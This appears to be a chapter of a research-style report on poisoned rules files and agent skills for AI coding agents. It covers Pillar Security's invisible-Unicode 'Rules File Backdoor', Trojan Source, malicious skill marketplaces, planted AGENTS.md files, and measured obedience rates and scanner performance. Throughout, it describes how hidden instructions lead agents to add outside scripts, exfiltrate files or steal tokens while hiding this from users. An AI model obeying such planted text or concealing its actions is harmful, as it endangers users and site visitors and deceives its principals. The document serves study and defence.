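The faulty rules described so far were ordinary mistakes that anyone could read. In March 2025 the Israeli company Pillar Security demonstrated a deliberately harmful rules file that looked harmless on screen. Pillar wrote the harmful part in characters that an editor normally doesn't display but a model still receives.

### What Pillar showed

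Pillar's co-founder Karliner (2025) named the technique the "Rules File Backdoor" in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, published on 18 March. A backdoor is a weakness that somebody plants in software to use later.

SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports that the visible rule instructed the agent to follow good practice for HTML5, the language of web pages. The hidden text instructed it to add a script from an outside website to its work, on the pretext that company security policy required the script, and not to mention the addition to the user.

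Karliner then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent produced a page that loaded the outside script but didn't mention the script in its reply. He recorded the same result with GitHub Copilot.

A script like this runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page, so it puts the website's visitors at risk as well as the developer who pasted the rules. Whoever controls the outside website can also change the script later. In the demonstration, the researchers kept the page to themselves.

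The script appeared in plain text in the finished page, where a developer who read the code could have found it. Karliner showed only that a reader of the rules file would miss the attack, although he claims that it "remains undetected during both generation and review phases". An extra script is easy to spot on a short page but would be harder to notice in a change to 40 files, particularly if the agent's summary left it out.

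Karliner also describes worse possibilities that he didn't demonstrate, such as weak encryption, login checks that an attacker can bypass, and code that leaks passwords.

### How text can be in a file but not on the screen

A text file stores each character as a number. In Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, this number is called a code point. To display a file, an editor looks up each code point in a font and draws the matching shape. Some code points only affect the characters around them, so the editor draws nothing for them.

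A language model's software converts all of the stored text into tokens without using a font, so the model also receives characters that a screen wouldn't display. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) attributes this difference between what the model receives and what a person sees to the way Unicode and fonts work, so the difference doesn't depend on a fault in any one product.

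A program that draws nothing for an invisible character is behaving correctly. If a font lacks a letter, the program should display a box in its place so that the reader knows something is missing. But the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, advises against displaying a box for a character that is normally invisible, and its *Display of Unsupported Characters* lists many such characters.

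Zero-width characters take up no space on the line. The zero-width joiner connects the characters on either side of it, which several Indian scripts need for correct letter shapes, and combines simple emoji into one. The zero-width non-joiner stops letters from joining in Persian and Arabic, and the zero-width space marks a point where a line may break.

Text-direction marks help with documents that mix languages such as English, which runs from left to right, and Hebrew, which runs from right to left. Unicode has rules for displaying the mixture, and an author can add a mark if those rules put the words in the wrong order.

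Tag characters are invisible counterparts of English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text, but the Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* describes that use as deprecated. A few emoji still use them. Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* reported the approval of three such flags, each of which consists of a basic flag followed by tag characters that identify the region.

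The table uses the word "library" to show how stored text can differ from displayed text. The hidden word is "books", and the byte counts are for UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode.

| What the file contains | What the screen shows | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "library" | library | 7 | 7 |
| The same word with one zero-width space inside it | library | 8 | 10 |
| The same word followed by "books" in tag characters | library | 12 | 27 |
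| The same word followed by "books" in a zero-width code | library | 47 | 127 |

Each invisible character still counts towards the length of the text, as UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Fundamentals* also illustrates. Tag characters can spell a hidden word letter by letter. Zero-width characters don't stand for letters, so a writer has to combine them in a code, as in Morse. The code in the last row needs eight characters for each hidden letter. Graves (2026) tested this code on several models in *Reverse CAPTCHA*.

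Many other characters can also be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. In all three, 130 of them had no visible effect. Other programs may display some of the 130, so a rules file that contains them can look normal in one editor but not in another.

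People knew before Pillar's demonstration that models could read tag characters. In 2024 Riley Goodside showed that pasted text with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT create an image. Johann Rehberger explained the trick in Embrace the Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* and suggested that models had learned to read the characters from their training data. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) discusses an honest use of hidden text, in which a teacher puts it in an assignment to help reveal whether a student pasted the assignment into a chatbot.

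Karliner names zero-width joiners and text-direction marks as examples of characters an attacker could use. But his references are about tag characters, which are the most likely to be used to encode whole sentences.

His reference list also contains invisible text. The title of Rehberger's article is followed by tag characters that spell out a joke instruction to a language model. Somebody probably copied the title without noticing the hidden text. The instruction is harmless, but it was published on a security company's website in an article about invisible text.

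### Trojan Source, the 2021 forerunner

The idea of hiding something from a code reviewer with Unicode is older than coding agents. In *Trojan Source*, a University of Cambridge paper that first appeared in 2021, Boucher and Anderson used text-direction marks to make program code look different from what the computer would run.

Programmers can write comments in their code, which are notes for people that the compiler ignores when it translates the code into a program the computer can run. Boucher and Anderson put direction marks inside comments so that the screen showed the characters in a different order from the file. In one example, the code on the screen seems to check whether a user is an administrator before it prints a message. In the file, the whole check is part of a comment, so the program prints the message for everyone.

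"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" demonstrated the method in twelve languages, including Python, JavaScript and C. It also reported that direction marks survive copying and pasting in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems. Developers often paste code from websites, so an attacker could post an example containing the marks and wait for somebody to copy it.

In Trojan Source's October 2021 tests, the editor vim displayed the direction marks as code numbers, but Visual Studio Code showed the misleading version of the text. The summary on the paper's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, calls for editors and code-hosting sites to make such characters noticeable and for compilers to reject the dangerous uses.

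Hiding instructions in a rules file is easier than hiding them in code because a rules file has no strict grammar to break. In code, a stray character often prevents compilation. When Boucher and Anderson put invisible characters in function names, nearly all the compilers rejected the code. But a model may ignore the hidden text in a rules file or mention it to the user, whereas a compiler always follows the code.

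GitHub responded to the research in 2021 by adding a warning to files that contain text-direction characters. *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* announced the change. Pillar raised a broader problem that includes tag characters, which don't affect text direction.

### How such a file might spread

Karliner calls the technique a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through something they take from a supplier. He says an attacker could spread a poisoned rules file by sharing it on a forum or in a community, contributing it to an open-source project, or putting it in a starter kit. He adds that forks would preserve it. His demonstration covers only the first part of this chain.

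| Step | Evidence in Karliner's post |
|---|---|
| The rules file looks harmless to a reader | Shown |
| The agent follows the hidden text and doesn't mention it | Shown with Cursor and Copilot |
| The hidden text doesn't appear when a maintainer reviews a contribution on GitHub | Reported as a finding, with no details of the test |
| A collection or project accepts the file | Argued |
| Strangers copy the file into their projects | Argued |
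| Forks pass the file on | Argued |
| The whole team's agents keep producing harmful code | Argued |

Pillar had a good reason not to test some steps. To find out whether cursor.directory would accept a poisoned rule, it would have had to submit one to a site that real developers use. Karliner shows the site and its repository as places where people find rules, but he doesn't report uploading anything.

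There is a fairly strong argument that the untested steps would work. The early collections took contributions through GitHub without requiring a test. If the review page didn't display the hidden text, a maintainer could read every visible word and still accept the contribution. Copying a whole file always keeps its invisible characters. Pasting should usually keep them too, judging by Boucher and Anderson's findings on direction marks, though a website or chat program may filter some out.

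Rules included in a starter kit would attract even less attention, because a developer looking through the new project has more obvious things to read.

Forks would keep the hidden text until their owners fetched a corrected version. If a repository had as many forks as Chang's CLAUDE.md, thousands of copies of a harmful line could remain after it was removed at the source. Many forks are probably never used, though, and a rules file does nothing until an agent loads it.

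Hidden text is less certain to survive when templates change in other ways. A developer who retypes or rewords a rule drops the invisible characters. In sanjeed5's conversion of awesome-cursorrules, a model read each old file and wrote new ones. If a file had been poisoned, the model might have dropped the hidden text, turned it into a visible rule or obeyed it during the conversion. Nobody has published a test of this.

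Karliner's claim about lasting effects also needs more evidence than he gives. A project's rules stay in force from one session to the next, and most of the files in the Leiden collection never changed, so a poisoned file could remain for a long time. But the demonstration used only one kind of request, for a new web page, with hidden instructions that suited it, so it doesn't show how often an agent would obey hidden instructions during ordinary work on an existing program.

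### Who should check a rules file?

Pillar told Cursor about the problem on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and said on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a fuller demonstration on 7 March. A day later Cursor repeated that this wasn't a vulnerability on its side.

Pillar contacted GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. These dates and replies all come from Karliner's account. The Hacker News mistakenly dates the disclosure to 2024.

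Pillar published its report six days after contacting GitHub and 20 days after contacting Cursor. Boucher and Anderson gave companies 99 days to fix their products before releasing *Trojan Source*. Pillar's shorter wait is easier to defend because both companies had already said they didn't consider the fix their responsibility.

The companies have a reasonable argument. A coding agent is supposed to obey its rules file, whoever wrote it. Many businesses put an outside script on all their pages, for example to count visitors, so a visible rule to add one would be normal. The user also chooses the file and decides whether to keep the code. People don't expect the maker of a text editor to vouch for every document opened in it.

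*Trojan Source* prompted a similar dispute. Some people argued that a compiler's job is to compile code and that other tools should look for suspicious text. The makers of many of the largest compilers, editors and code-hosting sites added defences anyway.

Cursor's position is weak because users can't check for characters they can't see. A user who read Pillar's whole file would have found only good advice about web pages. Cursor's editor both displays the rules and sends them to the model, so Cursor can more easily notice a difference between what the user sees and what the model receives. It could warn the user or leave the invisible characters out.

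Graves points out that removing every zero-width character would damage text in some languages and break emoji, so he recommends filtering for the particular characters and patterns that people use to hide text. A long run of tag characters outside a flag emoji is an easy case for such a filter, because it has hardly any legitimate use in a file of coding rules.

GitHub's reply concerns a different check, reading the code that the agent writes. This was sound advice, since it would have revealed the script in Pillar's demonstration. But reading the code works less well for subtle faults that many developers wouldn't recognise, such as weak encryption. It also gets harder as agents write more code between reviews.

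On balance, it is fair to hold users responsible for rules they can read, but the companies' case for doing so is much weaker when their own products don't display the text. Soon afterwards, GitHub (2025) addressed part of the problem by announcing a warning for files with hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's report.

### How much the demonstration proves

Pillar sells security products, and Karliner's post advertises the company's scanner for rules files, so the company had a commercial interest in making the danger look large. A press release carried by The Manila Times (2025) refers to "severe supply chain risks for millions of developers".

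To show the scale of the risk, Karliner cites a GitHub survey in which 97% of developers reported using AI coding tools. That figure doesn't measure how many of them copy somebody else's rules file and let an agent load it. Those are the developers exposed to this attack, and there is no good count of them.

The demonstration is more convincing than the claims around it. It is simple, it worked in products from two companies, and it fits what Goodside and Rehberger had already found. It shows that in early 2025 a hidden instruction in a rules file could change the code an agent wrote. But Karliner reports no success rate or number of attempts, so the agents may have followed the instruction nearly every time or only occasionally. Both products have also changed since then.

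He names no victim and doesn't claim that criminals had used the method. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, accordingly lists the case as an "Exercise" rather than an "Incident". Other accounts blur the difference:

- The headline of Techzine's *Hackers abuse AI code assistants with hidden instructions* suggests that attacks were already happening. The article also states that the script sent data to an outside server, which Karliner doesn't report.
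- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI-generated text in OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025) classifies the demonstration as an "AI Incident" with "direct and realized" harm. The page adds that its contents aren't the OECD's official view.

Anyone who counts attacks from such lists could therefore include this one by mistake.

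### Tests on later models

Graves tested invisible text on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In each of 30 trivia questions, he hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, so he could tell whether the model had followed the visible or the hidden text. He varied the type of invisible character, whether the model could run Python code, and whether it received a hint about the hidden text. The experiments produced 8,308 answers.

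The table gives the share of answers that followed the hidden text, averaged over the different levels of hint.

| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A code tool helps because the model can write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising them itself. But most of the high rates depend on the hints. Without a hint or a tool, no model followed the hidden text in more than 1.1% of cases. With a tool but no hint, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. With both a tool and a full explanation of the encoding, the rates reached 98% to 100% in the most extreme cases.

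The type of character also mattered. GPT-5.2 often followed the zero-width code when it had a tool and a hint, but almost never followed tag characters. Claude Opus 4 did better with tag characters. A company that tests its agent with only one kind of invisible text could therefore miss a weakness to another kind.

The cases without a hint are closest to Pillar's demonstration, because an attacker who explained the code in the visible part of a rules file would give a careful reader reason for suspicion. Taken alone, the low rates suggest that invisible text is a smaller danger than Karliner implies.

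Graves hid the text in a question rather than a rules file, and the difference could matter because a coding agent receives its rules as instructions to follow. Xu and Wu's experiments with outdated rules showed that agents readily obey such instructions. Coding agents also nearly always have tools for running code. Even a low rate of obedience could do damage if the poisoned file were a popular template. If agents loaded it in 10,000 sessions a day and obeyed it in 1% of them, about 100 sessions a day would be affected.

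The results may also be out of date. All five models are older than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Mehtiyev and colleagues used in their tests of outdated rules. Newer models may be better at reading invisible text, at refusing to act on it, or both.

Academic researchers have since measured how often coding agents obey poisoned rules files. The results range from almost never, in some tests in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), to more than 80% of attempts in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025).

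## Hidden or planted instructions reported since

Pillar's researchers made their own poisoned rules file, and so did the academics who later measured how often agents obey one. Nobody seems to have confirmed a real case of a malicious instruction written in invisible characters in a shared rules file or skill. But investigators have counted more than a thousand shared skills that contained malicious instructions in ordinary visible text or came with harmful programs, and two reports describe planted rules files, though neither file was a template.

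Here, an incident is a case in which somebody put a file where other people's agents could load it, even if it caused no harm, for example because a security program blocked it in time. In a demonstration, researchers make the file and try it on their own machines.

### Searches for invisible text

Johann Rehberger, who had explained the trick with tag characters before Pillar used it, applied it to skills in February 2026. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes a demonstration and a search. For the demonstration, he added an invisible instruction to his own copy of a skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection. Claude Code, with user approval for commands turned off, followed the instruction and ran a command. The trick also worked in GitHub Copilot with one of Anthropic's models. When Rehberger tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently noticed the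 hidden text and refused to follow it. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose.

He then scanned OpenAI's collection and ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills for the AI agent OpenClaw. Both contained invisible characters, but none formed instructions. Most belonged to emoji, and a few came from test files for security scanners. Rehberger doesn't say how many files he scanned, so we can't calculate a rate from his result. He publishes his scanner's code for anyone to use.

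In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) report a much larger search, covering the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub. Both work for the security company Radware, though they released their scanner and findings. They found invisible characters in 1,777 READMEs (0.09%) and decoded every passage by hand. Nearly all had an innocent explanation, such as flag emoji, Persian spelling or leftovers from copying and pasting.

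Only one README, in a public project, had an invisible instruction for coding agents. The instruction was to praise every contribution by a named person, address the repository's author by an honorific, and keep the request confidential. It looks like a joke, and no harm is known.

Nakibly and Babo also found invisible text that had spread by copying. Some GitHub users publish automatically generated lists of the repositories they have starred, with each repository's description. One description contained a well-known jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) in invisible characters, and it had been copied into several lists, probably without their owners noticing. The hidden text spread as Karliner argued it would, although it wasn't a rule and no agent is known to have acted on it.

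The study didn't include rules files, and there seems to be no comparable survey of them. READMEs are a poor substitute, because an attacker has more reason to choose a file that agents are meant to obey. The early collections would be easy to survey, since a program could check all the .cursorrules files in awesome-cursorrules for invisible characters in seconds.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

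As far as published accounts show, the largest known incident did not rely on invisible text. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Koi Security began examining ClawHub in late January 2026 and reported a coordinated campaign, now called ClawHavoc, on 1 February. By 5 February, a second security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

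The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills. They also inflated these skills' download counts and ratings, so the malicious skills appeared above the genuine ones. On Mac and Windows computers, the installed skills added programs that stole passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, an attacker needed one instruction file and an account more than a week old.

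The false download counts are a warning for anyone who picks rules by popularity, as the ranking on cursor.directory encourages people to do.

Other counts for ClawHub are hard to reconcile with this one. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of more than 800 planted skills, roughly 20% of the marketplace, which implies about 4,000 skills in total. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand. They chose candidates with their own scanner, MCP-scan, and didn't have time to check everything it flagged. They also counted a skill again if somebody republished it under another name. The 76 is therefore a minimum for confirmed listings, while the 1,184 covers everything that investigators attributed to one campaign.

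### Why surveys of skills give such different figures

The most careful survey found a far lower rate elsewhere. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the registries skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. They work at universities, and they published their detection program instead of selling it. Their check had several stages:

1. A program searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, with help from GPT-5.2. It flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.
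2. The researchers ran each flagged skill on an isolated computer that contained fake passwords and recorded what it did. In 762 cases, the skill did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection.

The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them, each disguised as a skill for a different well-known brand.

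The difference between 0.16% here and roughly 20% on ClawHub probably has more to do with the registries than with skills in general. SkillsMP mainly indexes skills from public GitHub repositories, whereas the ClawHavoc accounts uploaded theirs to ClawHub in bulk. In both places, one account was behind more than half of the known malicious skills, so one person's activity can change a count of listings by hundreds.

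Much higher percentages have also been reported, usually for skills that were flagged rather than confirmed as malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, analysed 31,132 skills from the same two registries. Liu and colleagues report that it flagged 26.1% as potentially risky but didn't establish which of those were malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, and notes that many of these may be false alarms.

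Nakibly and Babo's search for hidden text produced many false alarms. Besides READMEs, they searched 142.7 million GitHub issues (problem reports), pull requests and comments. Their language models labelled 1,019 of the items that reached the final review as attacks on agents. After reading them all, the researchers agreed with 32 of those labels and found another 11 attacks that the models had put in a different category.

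Hand-confirmed figures, by contrast, can be too low. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds, so they would miss one that waited for a certain date or only acted on a company's server. They reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and classed 93.2% as dormant malware. If that rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills. This seems too high, because a suspicious condition that never triggered in the test isn't proof of bad intent. The true number is probably above the 157 confirmed, but the sample is weak evidence that it's 25 times as high.

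Deletions also make every snapshot look safer. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those it first collected, because their repositories no longer existed. Some may have disappeared because someone found they were malicious.

A listing can have thousands of users or none, so these percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing something harmful. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) considers usage in choosing its 6,309 skills. It excludes skills that nobody uses, on the grounds that they expose nobody, and the most popular ones, which others already examine.

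### Hidden on the web page, visible in an editor

Liu and colleagues identified 632 problems across the 157 skills, such as an instruction to steal passwords or a command that downloads a harmful program. Most of these (84.2%) were in plain view in the skill's main instruction file. One skill for writing email made the agent send a secret copy of certain messages to an outside address and not mention it. Anyone who read the file could have seen this, but many people evidently install skills without reading them.

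Sixteen of the 632 problems fall into a category called "hidden instructions". The category includes instructions in HTML comments as well as invisible characters, so it's unclear whether any of the sixteen involve invisible characters. HTML comments are notes in the source text that don't show on GitHub's formatted page for a skill but appear as ordinary text in an editor. The simplified search pattern printed in the paper looks only for comments. GPT-5.2 also had to look for invisible characters, but the paper doesn't report whether it found any.

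Comments seem to be the usual way to hide text from people on GitHub. Of the 107 popular repositories whose READMEs had hidden text meant for AI, 105 hid it in comments. Only four of the 107 contained attacks, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two. In one attack, the project's own lead developer had added a message, encoded as a string of numbers and letters, telling models to buy a certain cryptocurrency.

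GitHub copies hidden comments on a large scale. A project can prepare a form for bug reports or pull requests, and GitHub inserts the form's text, including any comments, into each new one. Nakibly and Babo's models picked out 13,141 items with apparent instructions for AI, of which 7,890 (60%) contained only text from such forms. The people who submitted these items had passed on instructions they hadn't written and may not have seen. Most of this text was harmless, such as a request that agents leave part of the form for a human to fill in.

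Comments hide instructions less reliably in a rules file, because developers usually edit the file themselves and Claude Code strips some comments before loading it. Invisible characters would avoid both problems, but attackers have had little need for them while visible instructions work.

### A copied skill with three extra lines

One of the 157 skills comes close to the danger Karliner described, in which somebody adds a harmful instruction to a useful file and shares the result. It was a copy of a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations, with three lines added. Those lines made the agent run a script that sent the user's files to an outside server under the pretence of a backup.

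The skill's name included the words "Full Upload Injected", which an attacker would be unlikely to choose, so somebody may have made it to test a scanner or to show a colleague what was possible. Liu and colleagues still had good reason to report it, because an agent or a careless user could have installed it from a public registry.

The example also shows why a search for near-duplicates can't separate harmful copies from harmless ones. The presentation skill differed far less from its source than the extended spreadsheet skill that Zhu and colleagues describe, which shows no sign of bad intent. A reader who compared the presentation skill with its original line by line would find the addition immediately, but few users know an original exists.

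### Planted rules files

In October 2026, Forever Security reported a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes it as 13 KB of what seemed to be ordinary engineering guidelines. They included an instruction for Codex to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the attempt. All the text was visible, but the user would have had to know the file was there and read several pages to find the instruction.

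Nobody knows where the file came from. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever's researchers assume a website saved it to the Downloads folder, which a website can do without the user's approval. There is no sign that the customer copied the file from a collection of rules.

In the firm's tests, Codex followed the instruction in more than 90% of attempts, usually with a harmless program in place of the real package. Claude Code complied about 50% of the time, but with a different file. For that test, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md inspired by the one they had found, with instructions to obtain the user's login token (a digital key that keeps a person signed in). Because the files differed, the two rates don't show which agent is safer. TechRadar describes the file from the customer's computer as if it also contained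 instructions to steal tokens, which seems to merge the incident with the firm's experiment.

Forever sells software that watches coding agents, so it benefits when people worry about such files. Even allowing for that, 90% is much higher than Nakibly and Babo's results would suggest. They tested five current models on 43 attacks they had found in GitHub issues and pull requests. Four models never complied, and the fifth complied fully or partly in eight cases. The tests used single responses and simulated tools, and the models and attacks differed from Forever's. But the gap fits Xu and Wu's explanation of why agents obey outdated rules.

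Forever's researchers say OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that obeys the rules file in its folder is working as intended. Cursor gave Pillar a similar reply, but the argument is stronger here because the user could at least have read the text. Still, someone who never chose a rules file has no reason to look for one in Downloads, where Forever reports that about half of its customers run coding agents.

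In the other reported case, according to *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, a worm (malicious software that spreads by copying itself) planted a Cursor rule in the open-source project mantine-datatable. The rule was set to load in every chat and presented a harmful script as a normal part of project setup. The worm also changed other files so that the script could start without an agent, for instance when a developer ran the project's tests. Anyone who cloned or forked the project while the rule was in place would have received it too. This account appears on an unofficial mirror of Hacker News, so the details need confirmation.

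By contrast, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration. The company's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) used a malicious code library to plant a rules file in a single test project.

The table lists the main cases, including Pillar's for comparison. For surveys, the date is when the researchers collected the files.

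| Date | Where the file was | Invisible or visible text | Found or built by researchers | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Pillar's own rules file | Invisible | Built | None |
| January 2026 | 157 skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP | Mostly visible; 16 problems labelled "hidden", type not separated | Found | Number of victims unknown; registries removed the skills |
| January–February 2026 | At least 1,184 skills on ClawHub | No invisible text reported | Found | Theft of passwords and keys; number of victims unclear |
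| February 2026 | Rehberger's copy of an OpenAI skill | Invisible | Built | None |
| June 2026 | README of one public repository | Invisible | Found | None known; it asked for praise |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's test project | Visible | Built | None |
| October 2026 | A customer's Downloads folder | Visible | Found | None known; security software stopped it |
| Undated report | The project mantine-datatable | Visible | Found | Unclear |

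## Warnings, filters and vetting: what the checks catch

On 1 May 2025, six weeks after Pillar published its report, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning doesn't block the file or remove anything from it. GitHub asks readers to open the file in an editor that displays the hidden characters and check that they are necessary and don't disguise other text. In the notice, GitHub refers readers to Pillar's report and says that AI is especially likely to read such a file differently from a person.

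### Where GitHub's warning appears

The May notice covers files viewed on github.com. Two weeks later, GitHub added the warning to the page for a single commit, according to its *Commit details page May updates* (2025). Neither announcement mentions pull requests, where the maintainer of a collection decides whether to accept a stranger's template. A maintainer would be safer opening the contributed file or its commit than counting on a warning in the pull request.

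The warning is part of a web page, so someone who clones a repository from the command line won't see it. GitHub also warns users of gh skill, its command for installing skills, that it hasn't verified the skills and that they may contain hidden instructions. GitHub (2026) recommends previewing a skill before installing it, but doesn't say whether the preview displays invisible characters, many of which have no visible effect in a terminal.

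A copy from another website gets no warning either. A developer who presses "Copy" on cursor.directory never opens GitHub's page for the file.

### Displaying the characters or removing them

An editor can check text from any source. Visual Studio Code highlights hidden characters by default, but to reduce false alarms, it stopped highlighting invisible and look-alike characters when the surrounding text is visibly in a non-Latin script (Visual Studio Code, 2022).

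Cursor's editor also highlights look-alike letters. In the forum thread *Why some characters are marked out?*, a developer working on a game's translation file asked why some letters were marked, and the answer gave a setting that turns the highlighting off. That setting doesn't affect invisible characters, but the exchange suggests how false alarms lead people to disable a check. Visual Studio Code's settings can differ by file type, so a test file is useful for confirming that highlighting works in Markdown, the format of CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md.

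Toolmakers can instead remove invisible characters before the text reaches the model. Rehberger reported the problem in June 2025 to Sourcegraph, which made the coding agent Amp. As far as he could tell, Amp then began to clean its input. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, he writes that OpenAI seemed to be the only large model company that removed tag characters for every application using its models. He was writing as an outsider, but his account fits Graves's later tests, in which GPT-5.2 often followed instructions hidden in zero-width characters and almost never followed those hidden in tag characters. If a filter explains that result, it removed tag characters but not zero-width ones.

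Rehberger suggests displaying the hidden characters, but in Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* he calls removing them probably the most practical remedy. A tool would ideally do both, because removal protects people who never look at the file and display lets users see that someone has tampered with it.

Protection can differ even between products from the same company. Claude Code had begun to refuse hidden instructions by February 2026, but Embrace The Red reported that month that Anthropic's chat website, claude.ai, had no such protection for skills. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor do not appear to promise in their documentation that their coding agents remove invisible characters from rules files.

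### Three harmless files

Suppose the developer of the invented lending-library program tries three rules files:

- One has a rule to begin every release note with the emoji of a woman at a laptop. Unicode builds this emoji from a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop.
- Another contains the word "library" followed by "books" in tag characters.
- The last has a bad rule in plain English: "Report a task as finished without running the tests."

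The table shows how two filters would treat them. The stricter one flags any invisible character, while the other flags only runs of more than ten tag characters, which is roughly the rule Rehberger's scanner uses to assign a serious rating.

| File | Flags any invisible character | Flags more than ten tag characters in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Joined emoji | False alarm | No alarm |
| "books" in tag characters | Caught | Missed |
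| Bad rule in plain English | Missed | Missed |

A limit on length makes sense because the flag of England contains six tag characters, and a filter set off by it would annoy people for no benefit. The limit also lets through a hidden word such as "books", which needs only five. A hidden sentence such as "Use British spelling." has 21 and would set off both filters, so the text that gets through is mostly too short to do much.

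Neither filter can catch the bad rule, because they look for characters that conceal text, and the rule's bad advice is written in ordinary characters. They would also miss most of the malicious skills that investigators have found, and the file from the Downloads folder that Forever Security reported.

Nobody seems to have measured how often GitHub's warning or an editor's highlighting catches a harmful file. Nakibly and Babo's survey gives some idea of how common false alarms would be. It found 1,777 READMEs with invisible characters, and a warning on each would have been a false alarm for all but one. Readers would soon learn to ignore such warnings.

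### What the collections check

Cursor's manual review covers only its own marketplace, and awesome-cursorrules relies on its maintainer. Anthropic, which describes its process in more detail, scans each version of a plugin submitted to its directory for violations of the directory's rules and for security problems, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. The version then passes, fails or waits for a human reviewer. By default, a reviewer publishes each version that passes, though Anthropic lets some publishers' later versions go live automatically.

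It's unclear how closely anyone reads a plugin that passes the scan. On the directory's front page, Anthropic says that ordinary submissions get "basic automated review" and that only plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge get additional review. For users, the badge is therefore evidence that somebody looked closely at a plugin.

Anyone can also run a Claude Code marketplace outside the directory. Anthropic supplies a validation command for such marketplaces, but it checks the format, such as whether a required field is missing, so a plugin full of bad advice would pass. Claude Code does refuse to add an outside marketplace that uses one of Anthropic's official names, which stops the simplest kind of impersonation.

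In its reply to NVIDIA about the rules file that a malicious library planted in a test project, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. This is reasonable, since a program that can write a rules file can do plenty of harm without one. But that reasoning doesn't cover copied templates, where the attacker has no program running on the user's computer and relies entirely on the text.

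### How well scanners work

OpenClaw's skill registry runs three scanners on nearly everything it lists. *After the Party* (2026) reports that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three had checked, or 38%. The scanners look at different features and use different criteria, so a flag from one is rarely a verdict that the skill is malicious.

Several researchers have tested scanners on skills they had already classified as malicious or harmless. The table combines results from *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *SkillGate* (2026).

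| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| The same with a language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
| YARA (searches for known patterns) | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 82% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 33% | 28% |
| Cisco's scanner, local version | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |
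| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 0% | 0.55% |
| SkillGate | *SkillGate* | 76.9% | 1.13% |

Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in another, which used different skills and settings. For the 91% figure, the researchers chose how many alerts would count as a detection by trying the scanner on a separate set of skills. A scanner therefore has no single detection rate that a registry could advertise.

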